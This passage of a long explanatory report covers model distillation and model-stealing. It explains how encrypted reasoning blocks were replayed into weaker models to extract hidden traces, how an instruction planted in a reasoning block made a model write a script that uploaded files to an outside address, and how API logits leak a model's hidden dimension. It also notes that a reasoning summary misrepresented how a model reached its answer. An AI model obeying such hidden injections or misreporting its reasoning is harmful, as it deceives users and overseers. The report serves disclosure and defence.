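The best argument against this is that supervised fine-tuning comes early in training, and much of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a checker rewards the attempts that succeed. Another model's answers are of little use at this later stage because a model has to learn from its own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled data helps a developer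 get started but isn't essential. DeepSeek showed that a developer can do without it by training a reasoning model from a plain base model with reinforcement learning alone, though the process was less efficient and the result a little odd.

The post adds that Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write the same data, as American companies already do through firms like Mercor, but use models because they are cheaper. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback. It would hurt independent companies most. Large companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance would be hurt much less because they have plenty of data from their own products.

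This argument overlooks that a teacher can still help with reinforcement learning by writing the tasks and judging the attempts. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude for such work. Lambert replied in August that graders are messy, that nobody can afford to use a model like Fable on that scale, and that the samples Anthropic had reported were few, but Anthropic has since published larger counts. Alibaba probably would not have managed thousands of accounts and 151 million exchanges for data it found useless, although stolen cards and keys make even poor data worth collecting.

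A large number of exchanges does not show how much the student improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the teacher's data, and only the accused companies could do this with their own recipes. On the public evidence, distillation probably saves Chinese companies months when they enter a new field, such as agentic coding, but explains much less of how good their models eventually become. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that companies that distil American models can never overtake them. Lambert gives a counterexample in Interconnects. Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet at one time outperformed the larger Opus, and he credits this largely to distilling Opus well.

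### Dangerous abilities without the safeguards

Anthropic claims that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, because it learns to reason better in general. It also claims that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the student.

The second claim is easier to accept. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a student trained on the answers does not get a copy of them. The student would learn the teacher's habit of refusing only from refusals in the data, and developers tend to filter those out. The student can still be safe if its developer adds other safeguards, and whether Chinese companies add good ones depends on those companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios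 making a related complaint, more about politics than weapons, that distillation can strip out guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking".

The first claim is plausible, but Anthropic published no measurements with it. If it is right, blocking dangerous questions only partly protects a provider. Blocking led Zhipu's staff to give up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills, but a company that collects harmless mathematics and programming answers may still end up with a model better at finding software flaws.

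Wildeford and Bearman worry that distilled models could indirectly lead American companies to release riskier models. Some of these companies decide whether a release is safe by asking how much risk it adds to what people can already get. If a distilled model with weak safeguards is already on the internet, such a company can release a riskier model and truthfully say that it adds little risk.

### Whether to treat distillation as theft

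On 23 April 2026 Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memorandum accusing groups, mainly Chinese ones, of industrial-scale distillation. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he conceded that the copies do not fully match the originals but argued that they can look similar and sell for less. The government plans to share information with American companies, to help them coordinate, and to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. The State Department also asked its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments.

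The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions. If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Anthropic has asked Congress to make it easier for American companies to share information about threats, which it believes antitrust rules hinder. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports, however, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already agreed to exchange information about distillation. Anthropic has also asked Congress to close loopholes in the chip controls and to penalise the companies responsible for copying models.

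Wildeford and Bearman would go further. They would put the accused companies on the Entity List, which requires a licence for American exports to them, and use a 2023 law on trade secret theft to sanction both the companies and the proxy services that supply them with access. They concede that the size of the effect is "unclear and disputed", but argue that companies will do it again if they are caught and not punished.

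*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) makes the fullest case for restraint. A distiller never obtains the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say what has been stolen. Copyright protects code, which distillation does not copy, and American law does not recognise a model as an author, so the answers are not the provider's property either. Distillation does not require anyone's patented method. Trade secret law protects information that its owner takes care to keep secret, but the provider sells these answers to anyone with an account. The closest precedent, *Compulife v. Newman*, allowed a claim over the mass collection of online insurance quotes, but those quotes came from a private database that the defendant was accused of rebuilding. A distiller does usually break the provider's terms of service, but calling every such breach theft would stretch the word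 to cover almost anything.

Sokhansanj thinks legal action against distillers is more likely to succeed when it targets how they gain access. Under the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren*, someone with permission to use a computer system does not commit hacking merely by using it for a bad purpose. But using false identities to return after a ban may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The government could help companies find such accounts, share what they learn without fear of antitrust suits, and bring cases.

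He also warns against going further and creating a new property right in a model's answers. AI companies trained their models on other people's writing, used open-source software and published research, and improve their products with their users' data. Such a right would let them stop others from learning from their models in turn. It would also hurt American universities and start-ups that train open models. Lambert similarly fears that the phrase "distillation attack" will taint an ordinary research method, although he supports stopping companies that break through an API's protections.

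On safety, Sokhansanj proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, measure whether distillation improves dangerous abilities, whether it removes safeguards, and whether models that anyone can already download would help a malicious user just as much. He would accept stronger measures if the risk proves serious, but argues that for now Congress would be writing rules for a threat nobody has measured.

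Two of his supporting points have weakened since July. He noted that DeepSeek had built some of China's strongest models despite making only 150,000 exchanges with Claude. Anthropic has since counted 12.1 million in two weeks, although DeepSeek was already strong before that. He also wrote that a trade secret claim would look different if distillers could get at hidden reasoning, and that there was no evidence they could. Anthropic now says that Moonshot and DeepSeek have done so, which gives providers a better legal argument than they had in the summer. His practical advice holds up better, because the companies Anthropic describes relied on false identities and resold access, and existing law can address both.

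## Recovering and protecting hidden reasoning

Anthropic has accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of accessing Claude's hidden reasoning. In The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company calls transcripts of that reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for training a copy. The big American providers send full reasoning traces to customers only in encrypted form, but in 2026 outsiders found a way to read them.

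### Why traces make better training data

Suppose a teacher model answers "What is 17 × 24?" with "408". A student trained on that pair learns to make "408" more probable after that question, but the pair doesn't show how to compute the answer. The teacher's trace might show that 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and 340 + 68 is 408. Each step is easy to predict from the ones before it, and the same method works for other numbers.

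The training procedure barely changes. The developer still makes the teacher's text more probable, but the text is now the trace t followed by the answer y, so the quantity to minimise is

L = −Σ ln q(t, y | x)

A reasoning trace can be thousands of tokens long, and the student model learns from every token. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) points out that a trace reveals how the teacher model split up the problem and what it concluded along the way, which the final answer alone does not.

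Training a model on another model's answers alone can lower its performance. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on the answers of DeepSeek's R1 without the reasoning. Its score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 71.2% to 61.0%. They suspect that Qwen's makers had tuned it for this benchmark, so further training could easily lower its score. In the s1 experiment, by contrast, a larger Qwen model improved sharply after training on only 1,000 examples that included the reasoning. The models and tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but the results differ in the expected direction.

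### Why customers store the reasoning

A model often needs its earlier reasoning later in the same task. The espresso firm's chatbot, for example, needed two requests to answer one question about an order. Without its reasoning from the first request, the model would have had to work out again why it had looked up the order.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google return the trace to the customer's software, which sends it back with the next request. This design is called stateless because the provider doesn't have to keep the trace for every open conversation on its own servers between requests. The provider encrypts the trace so that customers can't read it, and may add a readable summary.

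The resulting encrypted reasoning block also includes an authentication tag, a short code that the provider computes from the block's contents with a secret key. If a customer changes even one character of the block, the tag no longer matches and the provider can reject the block. Without this check, customers could steer the model by tampering with its reasoning.

A valid tag proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it. It proves that the block belongs to the conversation in which it arrives only if the provider also included details of that conversation when computing the tag.

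### Blocks that worked anywhere

In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green showed that customers could return blocks out of order or in a different conversation. He reported this to the providers, who, by his account, did not acknowledge any security implications.

Panfilov and colleagues tested Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in early July and found that blocks issued to one customer also worked for other customers and with other models from the same provider. Each provider appeared to use one key for all customers and models, which lets a customer switch models mid-conversation without losing the reasoning. The Gemini models in the main comparison could all read one another's blocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from all earlier generations. Claude models could also read one another's blocks, except that only Fable 5 could read blocks from Fable 5.

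This convenience created a weak point because a provider's server decrypts any valid block before the model reads it. The strongest models are trained to refuse to repeat their reasoning, and filters check their output, but smaller and cheaper models often have less of this training and filtering. An attacker could therefore get a block from a strong model, send it to a weak model from the same provider, and prompt the weak model to copy out the contents, without breaking the encryption or tricking the strong model.

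The researchers had no original traces to compare with the recovered text, so they checked its length. On 120 programming problems, the number of recovered tokens mostly tracked the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported for billing. A matching length does not guarantee matching words, but a weak model that was inventing or summarising the text would be unlikely to produce the right length so often.

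Panfilov and colleagues estimate that decoding 10,000 traces of 12,000 tokens each would have cost about $720 at the price of Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model. The attacker also has to pay for the strong model's reasoning, unless somebody else already has. Developers publish records of their agents' work online with the reasoning blocks still in them. An attacker who collected those records would never have to query the strong model, so monitoring that model would not detect the copying.

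Hidden reasoning can also contain dangerous information that the visible answer leaves out. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a question about car theft, worded so that the model would reason about the subject but include only advice for car makers in its answer. The decoded trace named the weaknesses that thieves exploit. Developers are reluctant to train models to keep such information out of their reasoning, because a model might then learn to disguise its thinking, which would make it harder to monitor. Providers therefore depend on keeping the reasoning hidden.

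In a more exploratory test, Panfilov and colleagues started Moonshot's Kimi K3 off with a short piece of decoded Opus 4.8 reasoning. K3's visible answers shifted towards Claude's style and in some cases nearly matched Claude's wording. Training on Claude's traces would explain this, but any model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, so the result is only a hint of such training.

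### Secrets in published logs

The flaw also exposed data from people who were not involved in distillation. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 agent sessions that users had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, and decoded the 315,320 reasoning blocks in them. They recovered 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data. Many of the personal items were fictional, because some sessions came from benchmarks that give an agent an invented identity with a passport number and a payment card.

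The genuine sessions still yielded 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses. Only 0.3% of blocks contained anything sensitive, but a session has many blocks, and 4.9% of sessions leaked at least one real item. A language model did the labelling, so the figures include some errors. The researchers deleted the secrets after counting them, so the figures don't show how many keys still worked.

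Of the 704 sensitive items from genuine sessions, 64 appeared nowhere in the visible conversation, so users could not have found them by reading their own logs. Some may have come from the assistant's memory of earlier chats. Others may have stayed in the encrypted text after the user deleted them from the readable part. One common cause was a request to clean up a session before sharing it. The model would go back through the history and list, in its hidden reasoning, the passwords it had to remove.

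An attacker could also hide instructions in an encrypted block of reasoning. The researchers had one OpenAI model reason about an instruction to back up every PowerPoint file to an outside address, saved the encrypted block, and put it into a conversation with a newer model. When asked for a script to add a slide, the newer model wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to that address. Neither the user nor a program scanning the visible text can see this prompt injection. The attack requires the victim to continue somebody else's saved session, which researchers sometimes do to avoid repeating a long and expensive run.

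Panfilov and colleagues reported the attacks to the providers, as well as to Microsoft and Hugging Face, before publishing in August. The providers acknowledged the report, and the attacks then stopped working.

### The campaign against OpenAI in July

Copiers had meanwhile been trying the same approach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts, starting in the first week of July, to extract reasoning. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning in readable form, in some cases by copying an encrypted block from one conversation and asking a model in another to transcribe it. They did not break the encryption or get into stored conversations.

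The campaign started small and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI counted 16,000 requests matching one extraction pattern from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that related prompts came from a group of more than 15,000 users and that OpenAI had shut the activity down by 28 July.

The 16,000 requests came from 4,000 users, or about four each, which is again too few to stand out on a single account. The total is also far below the million or so prompts in a typical fine-tuning dataset, though 16,000 full traces would be 16 times what the s1 researchers used. OpenAI says the requests were "not necessarily successful", and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that the company gave no success rate.

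OpenAI attributes a core cluster of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but is unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group. It has not said how many of the users had a link to Moonshot, and its claim that associated people took part is weaker than a claim that the company ordered it. But Anthropic separately reports that Moonshot saved encrypted blocks from Claude and had Claude turn them back into readable text in new sessions. Two providers with separate systems describe the same method and company, which makes both accounts more believable, even though both providers compete with Moonshot.

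Moonshot had already denied in July that it built Kimi K3 by distillation. The July peak is not evidence for or against that denial, because it came eight days after Moonshot released K3.

### Storing the trace or tying it down

A provider can keep reasoning traces on its own servers and give the customer only a random identifier, so there is no encrypted text to replay or leak. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more storage and a more complicated API. It would also conflict with agreements that prevent the provider from storing customers' requests. Another option is to delete the reasoning after every answer, as some open Qwen models allow, but the model then has to work things out again.

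Blocks can stay with the customer if the provider binds each one to its context. The provider hashes the system prompt and all the earlier messages, and includes the hash in the block's authentication tag along with identifiers for the customer and the conversation. When the customer sends the block back, the provider recomputes the tag from the new request. If someone has moved the block to another conversation, the earlier messages differ, so the tags don't match and the server doesn't pass the block to a model.

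Anthropic and OpenAI have both introduced versions of this check, although neither is known to use exactly this recipe. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now verifies that a block returns with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it. If they differ, the request fails, or the developer can choose to have the block dropped. On some models only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can have it read. How much of this applies depends on the model and the account's age:

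| Claude models | Block must return with its original context | Only the creating account or a linked one can use the block |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All API accounts | Yes |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Accounts created since 31 August 2026 | Not listed |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. A reseller with older accounts can still rewrite the context around an Opus 5.5 block, though other safeguards apply. The account rule protects users whose logs leak. It also makes harvested blocks harder to use after a ban, because the copier cannot simply move them to a new account.

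OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released on 17 November, tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* explains that if a customer rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed it, and that older models with weaker protections can no longer read the new models' reasoning. Anthropic has similar limits on passing reasoning to weaker models. These restrictions block the method that Panfilov and colleagues used.

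### Teaching models to refuse, and checking the text

Binding cannot stop someone from asking a model about its reasoning in the original conversation, because the model must be able to read a trace to use it. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted blocks "can never be more than semi-hidden".

OpenAI therefore trains its models to recognise extraction attempts and refuse to reveal their reasoning, while still explaining their answers to people with ordinary questions. The boundary is hard to draw because a good explanation will resemble part of the trace, as when a customer of the espresso firm asks why the bot refused a refund. The small, cheap models also need refusal training, since any model that can read a block can leak it.

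Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, add another check that does not depend on the model's own judgement. OpenAI uses some to detect extraction attempts in incoming requests and others to check the model's output. The output checks include text passed to tools, because a model could copy its reasoning into a search query or a file without showing it in the chat. Since answers normally appear word by word as the model writes them, OpenAI also added checks to hold back any parts that might expose reasoning.

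Anthropic uses two classifiers in sequence. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic considers the system about as robust as the one that stops Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and says its false positive rate is below 0.1%. Even at that low rate, the system could block up to a thousand of every million legitimate requests. Anthropic also now charges for some blocked requests.

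### What the published reductions measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, on early evidence, that the new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports falls in the success rate of attacks. The two companies measured very different things:

| Company | What it measured | Change |
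|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude | 90–99% lower |
| OpenAI | Success of automated attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% to 0.2% |
| OpenAI | Success of automated attacks on reasoning in the current request | 22.9% to 0.9% |

Anthropic's number has the advantage of coming from real attackers, but the company can count only the extraction it recognises. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that Anthropic measures only its own platform and that copiers may have moved to other providers. The fall also followed several changes at once, including bans on tens of thousands of accounts, so it cannot be credited to any one of them. Anthropic admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude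 de ses copieurs*.

OpenAI's numbers come from an internal test in which six attacker models tried to extract reasoning and adapted to the system's responses. It compared GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, so the difference reflects both the new model and the new safeguards. The test did not directly measure how many traces copiers obtained, but its results give a rough estimate of how many attempts they would need. If each attempt were one request and the rates held in real use, a copier would have needed about two attempts for each trace from an earlier request, and would now need about 500. For the current request, the number would rise from about four to about 110. Hundreds of failures per trace would also make the copier far easier to detect.

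The two rates are also plausibly related to the repairs. Attacks on the current request used to succeed less often than replays from an earlier conversation, but now succeed more often. Binding blocks those replays, while protection against attacks on the current request relies on refusal training and classifiers.

### Rebuilding a trace from the answer

Even if a provider protects the reasoning trace perfectly, a copier can still see the answer and, usually, a summary. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov developed Trace Inversion to test how much a copier can do with these.

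The attacker asks an open reasoning model, whose traces are public, 10,000 questions and uses another model to shorten each trace into a summary like the ones the target provider returns. The attacker then trains an inversion model on these examples to take a question, an answer and a summary and write a long trace that connects them. Finally, the attacker sends 10,000 different questions to the target, runs its answers and summaries through the inversion model, and trains a student model on the resulting traces.

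The researchers checked the method on R1, whose real traces are available for comparison. They built the inversion model from the traces of a much weaker model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its reconstructions were 81% as long as R1's traces and scored 52.8 out of 100 for token overlap with them. An untrained model given only a prompt scored 35.4, so a good part of the overlap comes from writing about the same problem. Leaving out the summaries lowered the score only to 49.0, which suggests that a provider would gain little by withholding them.

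A student doesn't need the teacher's real trace, however, only a useful one. The researchers trained small students on reconstructed traces from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, which hides its reasoning:

| Student | Test | Trained on reconstructed traces | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | MATH500 | 52.4% | 16.4% with answers and summaries |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | JEEBench (science and mathematics) | 31.6% | 19.7% with the weak model's own traces |
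| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | MATH500 | 76.0% | 68.4% with answers only |

Llama's large gain may have come partly from R1, a strong reasoner, and not from OpenAI's model, because the inversion model in that case had learned from R1. The JEEBench result is better evidence of a gain from OpenAI's model, because the inversion model there had learned only from the weak model. The weak model's own traces helped the student much less, so the difference probably came from GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries. On MATH500, Qwen gained less than five points over its score before any training.

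Reconstructed traces sometimes worked better than real ones, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the dead ends and changes of direction in real reasoning. Their student models and the target model were all small. It is unclear whether the method would help a company that already trains strong reasoning models, since such a company can produce clean traces itself.

### How much the exact trace adds

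OpenAI studied how much real reasoning traces help a model learn a dangerous skill. It trained two versions of one pretrained student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version learned from the final responses, reasoning summaries and tool calls that users normally see. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that, after supervised fine-tuning, the version trained on exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks than the version trained on summaries. After both versions also went through reinforcement learning, the one trained on exact traces led only with the largest amount of computation tested. With less computation, the one trained on summaries did better.

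OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the spread of hacking abilities. The results support a modest version of this claim. Exact traces helped most at the first and least expensive stage, and later training removed much of the advantage. This fits the argument that distilled data gives a developer more of a head start than a lasting lead. Because the study compares two kinds of distillation, it does not measure how much a student gains from a provider's visible output compared with no distillation. Trace Inversion suggests that this gain can be considerable. Hiding traces makes copying slower and less efficient, but a provider that wants more protection has to limit who can collect its answers.

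### What honest developers lose

Customers generally pay for reasoning tokens that they cannot read. The summaries they see instead are much shorter, about a quarter of the length for GPT-5.4 mini, and can mislead. Panfilov and colleagues compared a summary from Claude Opus 4.8 with the decoded trace for a contest problem about a pentagon. The summary described a careful calculation from the side lengths. In the trace, the model first recognised the problem and stated the answer, and only then tried to derive it. A developer who relied on the summary to judge whether the model could solve new problems would have overestimated its ability.

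Developers also can't check a block for personal data or planted instructions. Panfilov and colleagues advise deleting every reasoning block from a log before sharing it if the agent has seen anything private. People who published sessions before the repairs should also replace any password or key the agent had access to, since copies of those blocks may remain online, and they are unreadable only while the providers' defences hold.

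The repairs also create work for developers. Many applications edit a conversation as it goes on, most often by compressing old messages into a summary when the text gets too long (compaction). Others insert reminders or change the list of tools. Under Anthropic's new rules, these edits can cause errors. Developers can have the affected blocks dropped, but the model may then produce many more tokens, and Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap. Anthropic also offers its own compaction feature and a way to change tools without editing earlier messages, which solve the problem for developers willing to rebuild that part of their software around them.

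Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider no longer encrypting older models' reasoning. This would let many more people examine how models reason, which only a few safety researchers can do today. Copiers such as MiniMax seem to prefer the newest models, so the commercial loss might be small. However, Lambert found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and older models' traces can also contain dangerous information. Unencrypted reasoning would not always be easy to follow, either. Parts of GPT-5's decoded reasoning were so clipped and garbled that even a developer with full access would have struggled to understand them.

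## Inferring a model's parameters from API outputs

Someone who trains a student model on another model's answers copies its behavior without learning its parameters. In a few cases an outsider can also calculate parameters directly, because some APIs return numbers along with the text, and those numbers depend on the parameters in a known way.

### Small models as equations to solve

Amazon and other companies were selling predictions from small machine-learning models well before ChatGPT. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a customer could copy such models almost perfectly. The simplest kind was logistic regression, which turns a list of d numbers x, such as a person's age and income, into a probability. It has a weight for each input, written together as w, and a constant β:

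f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who knows f(x) can undo the outer function to get w·x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy logistic regressions. On Amazon's service, they took 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy a 650-parameter model that recognised handwritten digits. They had trained the model themselves to avoid attacking a real customer.

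A small neural network with 2,225 parameters was harder to copy because the equations for its parameters are nonlinear, so a solver can reach a wrong solution. After 2,225 queries the copy agreed with the original on 98.7% of test cases, and after 11,125 queries on 99.96%.

The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) reports that equation solving takes one to four queries per parameter and requires the attacker to know the model's architecture. At one query per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would take 70 billion queries. A language model can return more numbers per query than a small classifier, but the equations would involve dozens of nonlinear layers, and no known method can solve them. Attackers also cannot make tiny changes to the input and see how the output changes, as they can with some other neural networks, because a language model accepts only whole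 tokens.

### Why the last layer is exposed

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, got round this by starting at the output end. After all its nonlinear layers, a language model has reduced the prompt to a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The length d is the model's hidden dimension. The last layer is a matrix W with one row for each of the N tokens in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score, also called a logit:

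z = Wh

A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

W has far more rows than columns. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 8,192. For any prompt, z is a sum of the d columns of W, weighted by the entries of h. So although z has N entries, every possible z lies in a space of at most d dimensions.

Suppose an attacker collects the scores for m prompts and sets them side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. Then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the m hidden vectors. The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are not combinations of the others, and a product cannot have a higher rank than either of its factors. Therefore

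rank(Q) ≤ d

The rank of the logit matrix equals the hidden dimension d if W and H both have rank d, which is normally true once the number of prompts, m, is at least d. The attacker adds prompts until the rank stops rising and takes that final rank as d.

### A vocabulary of four tokens

Imagine a tiny model for an espresso repair shop, with four tokens in its vocabulary and a hidden dimension of two. An attacker sees these scores for three prompts, but not W or the hidden vectors:

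| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gasket | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| valve | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| hose | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| pump | 1 | −2 | −5 |

The third column is twice the second minus the first. For "valve", that is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Any further prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two columns, so the rank is two, and the attacker learns that the hidden dimension is also two.

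The first two columns also work as a copy of the last layer. Suppose the rows of the true W are (1, 0) for "gasket", (0, 1) for "valve", (1, 1) for "hose" and (1, −1) for "pump", and the first two prompts produced the hidden vectors (2, 1) and (1, 3). The attacker's rows are (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2). These are the true rows multiplied by the matrix G whose columns are the two hidden vectors.

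The attacker does not know G, but the recovered last layer has the same linear relations between tokens as the original. In both layers, the row for "hose" is the sum of the rows for "gasket" and "valve". More queries would not reveal G, because a model with the attacker's last layer and suitably adjusted earlier layers would give exactly the same outputs.

With a real model, rounding errors prevent any column from being an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which writes Q as UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions, and Σ holds a singular value for each one, which measures how much of the data lies along it. Directions that come from the model have large values and those that come from rounding have tiny ones, so d is the number of values before the sharpest relative drop. If we keep only the first d directions, UΣ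 equals WG for some unknown invertible d × d matrix G, as in the toy example.

The method estimated the hidden dimension to within one for five of six open models. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, it gave 757 because the model uses only 757 at ordinary numerical precision.

### From an API to the full scores

Commercial APIs did not return every score. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to keep a model from using a certain word. Customers could also use the bias to raise any token into the top five. Each log-probability in a response equals the token's biased score minus a constant shared by all tokens, so subtracting one log-probability from another and removing the known bias gives the difference between the original scores.

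One of the five places must hold a reference token, so each request reveals four new scores. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Finding only the hidden dimension takes fewer requests, since the attacker needs scores for just slightly more than d tokens.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
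|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, and the extracted layers were nearly identical to the real ones after accounting for G.

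Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected almost 6,000 sets of scores from gpt-3.5-turbo, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true embedding size was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs could have inflated the count. From this they guessed that the model used about 7 billion parameters at a time. Both guesses are plausible, but the drop supports only an upper limit of about 4,650 on the embedding size.

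### How much of the model this is

The last layer of the largest LLaMA has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion parameters. The layer is useless alone because it needs the hidden vectors that the other layers compute. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond this layer and no immediate practical consequences of learning it. Finlayson and colleagues thought a competitor could not use the hidden dimension to improve its own model.

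Once attackers know the d-dimensional space in which the scores lie, they need only d scores to work out the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this would reduce the requests needed for each full set of probabilities on a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from at least 20,000 to about 800, which would help with distillation. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proves that full probabilities also contain the final hidden vector, up to a linear transformation, and that vector can help an attacker reconstruct a hidden prompt.

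The hidden dimension is also a trade secret, since it gives a rough indication of a model's size and running costs. In 2024, one dollar was enough to learn the exact hidden dimension of ada. Until then, a provider could reasonably assume that customers would never learn an exact fact about its model's parameters.

### What the repair took away

Google and OpenAI changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. Removing log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, since a customer can raise a token's bias step by step until the model picks that token. This takes about 3.7 requests per score, compared with 0.25 when log-probabilities are available. Removing the bias option stops the attack, but developers also use it to force answers into a fixed format or to imitate fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which keeps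 one common use. They also suggested widening the last layer with small random values, so that GPT-2 Small, for example, appears to have a hidden dimension of 1,024.

Log-probabilities have also become scarcer. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, lists what the big providers' models return:

| Model | Log-probabilities | Most alternatives per token |
|---|---|---|
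| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes | 20 |
| o1, GPT-5 | No | – |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | – |
| All Claude models | No | – |

The list ends in March 2026, before GPT-6 and Gemini 4. General documentation can overstate what a given model offers, because an interface may support an option that the model does not. For example, *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) cites OpenAI and Google interfaces that document up to 20 alternatives.

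The 2024 attacks are probably only part of the reason for these limits. Anthropic never offered log-probabilities, and OpenAI's restrictions follow the spread of reasoning models. In the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an OpenAI error message: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer wanted log-probabilities as a cheap measure of confidence when sorting text into categories. The API returned them with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list when the developer also asked for answers in a fixed structure.

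Many developers use one model to grade another's work, and they lose a standard tool when an API withholds log-probabilities. The usual method weights each possible grade by its probability, which gives a finer score than a single grade such as "4 out of 5". Hsiao instead prompted the model to argue both sides before deciding and to state its confidence, and warned it that it had been overconfident. On a set of fact-checking tasks, this cut the average gap between Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated confidence and its accuracy from 8.9% to 3.8%. On the newer GPT models, the prompt also worked better than log-probabilities on subjective questions. Developers can therefore grade without log-probabilities, but the longer answers cost more.

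### Estimating size from less

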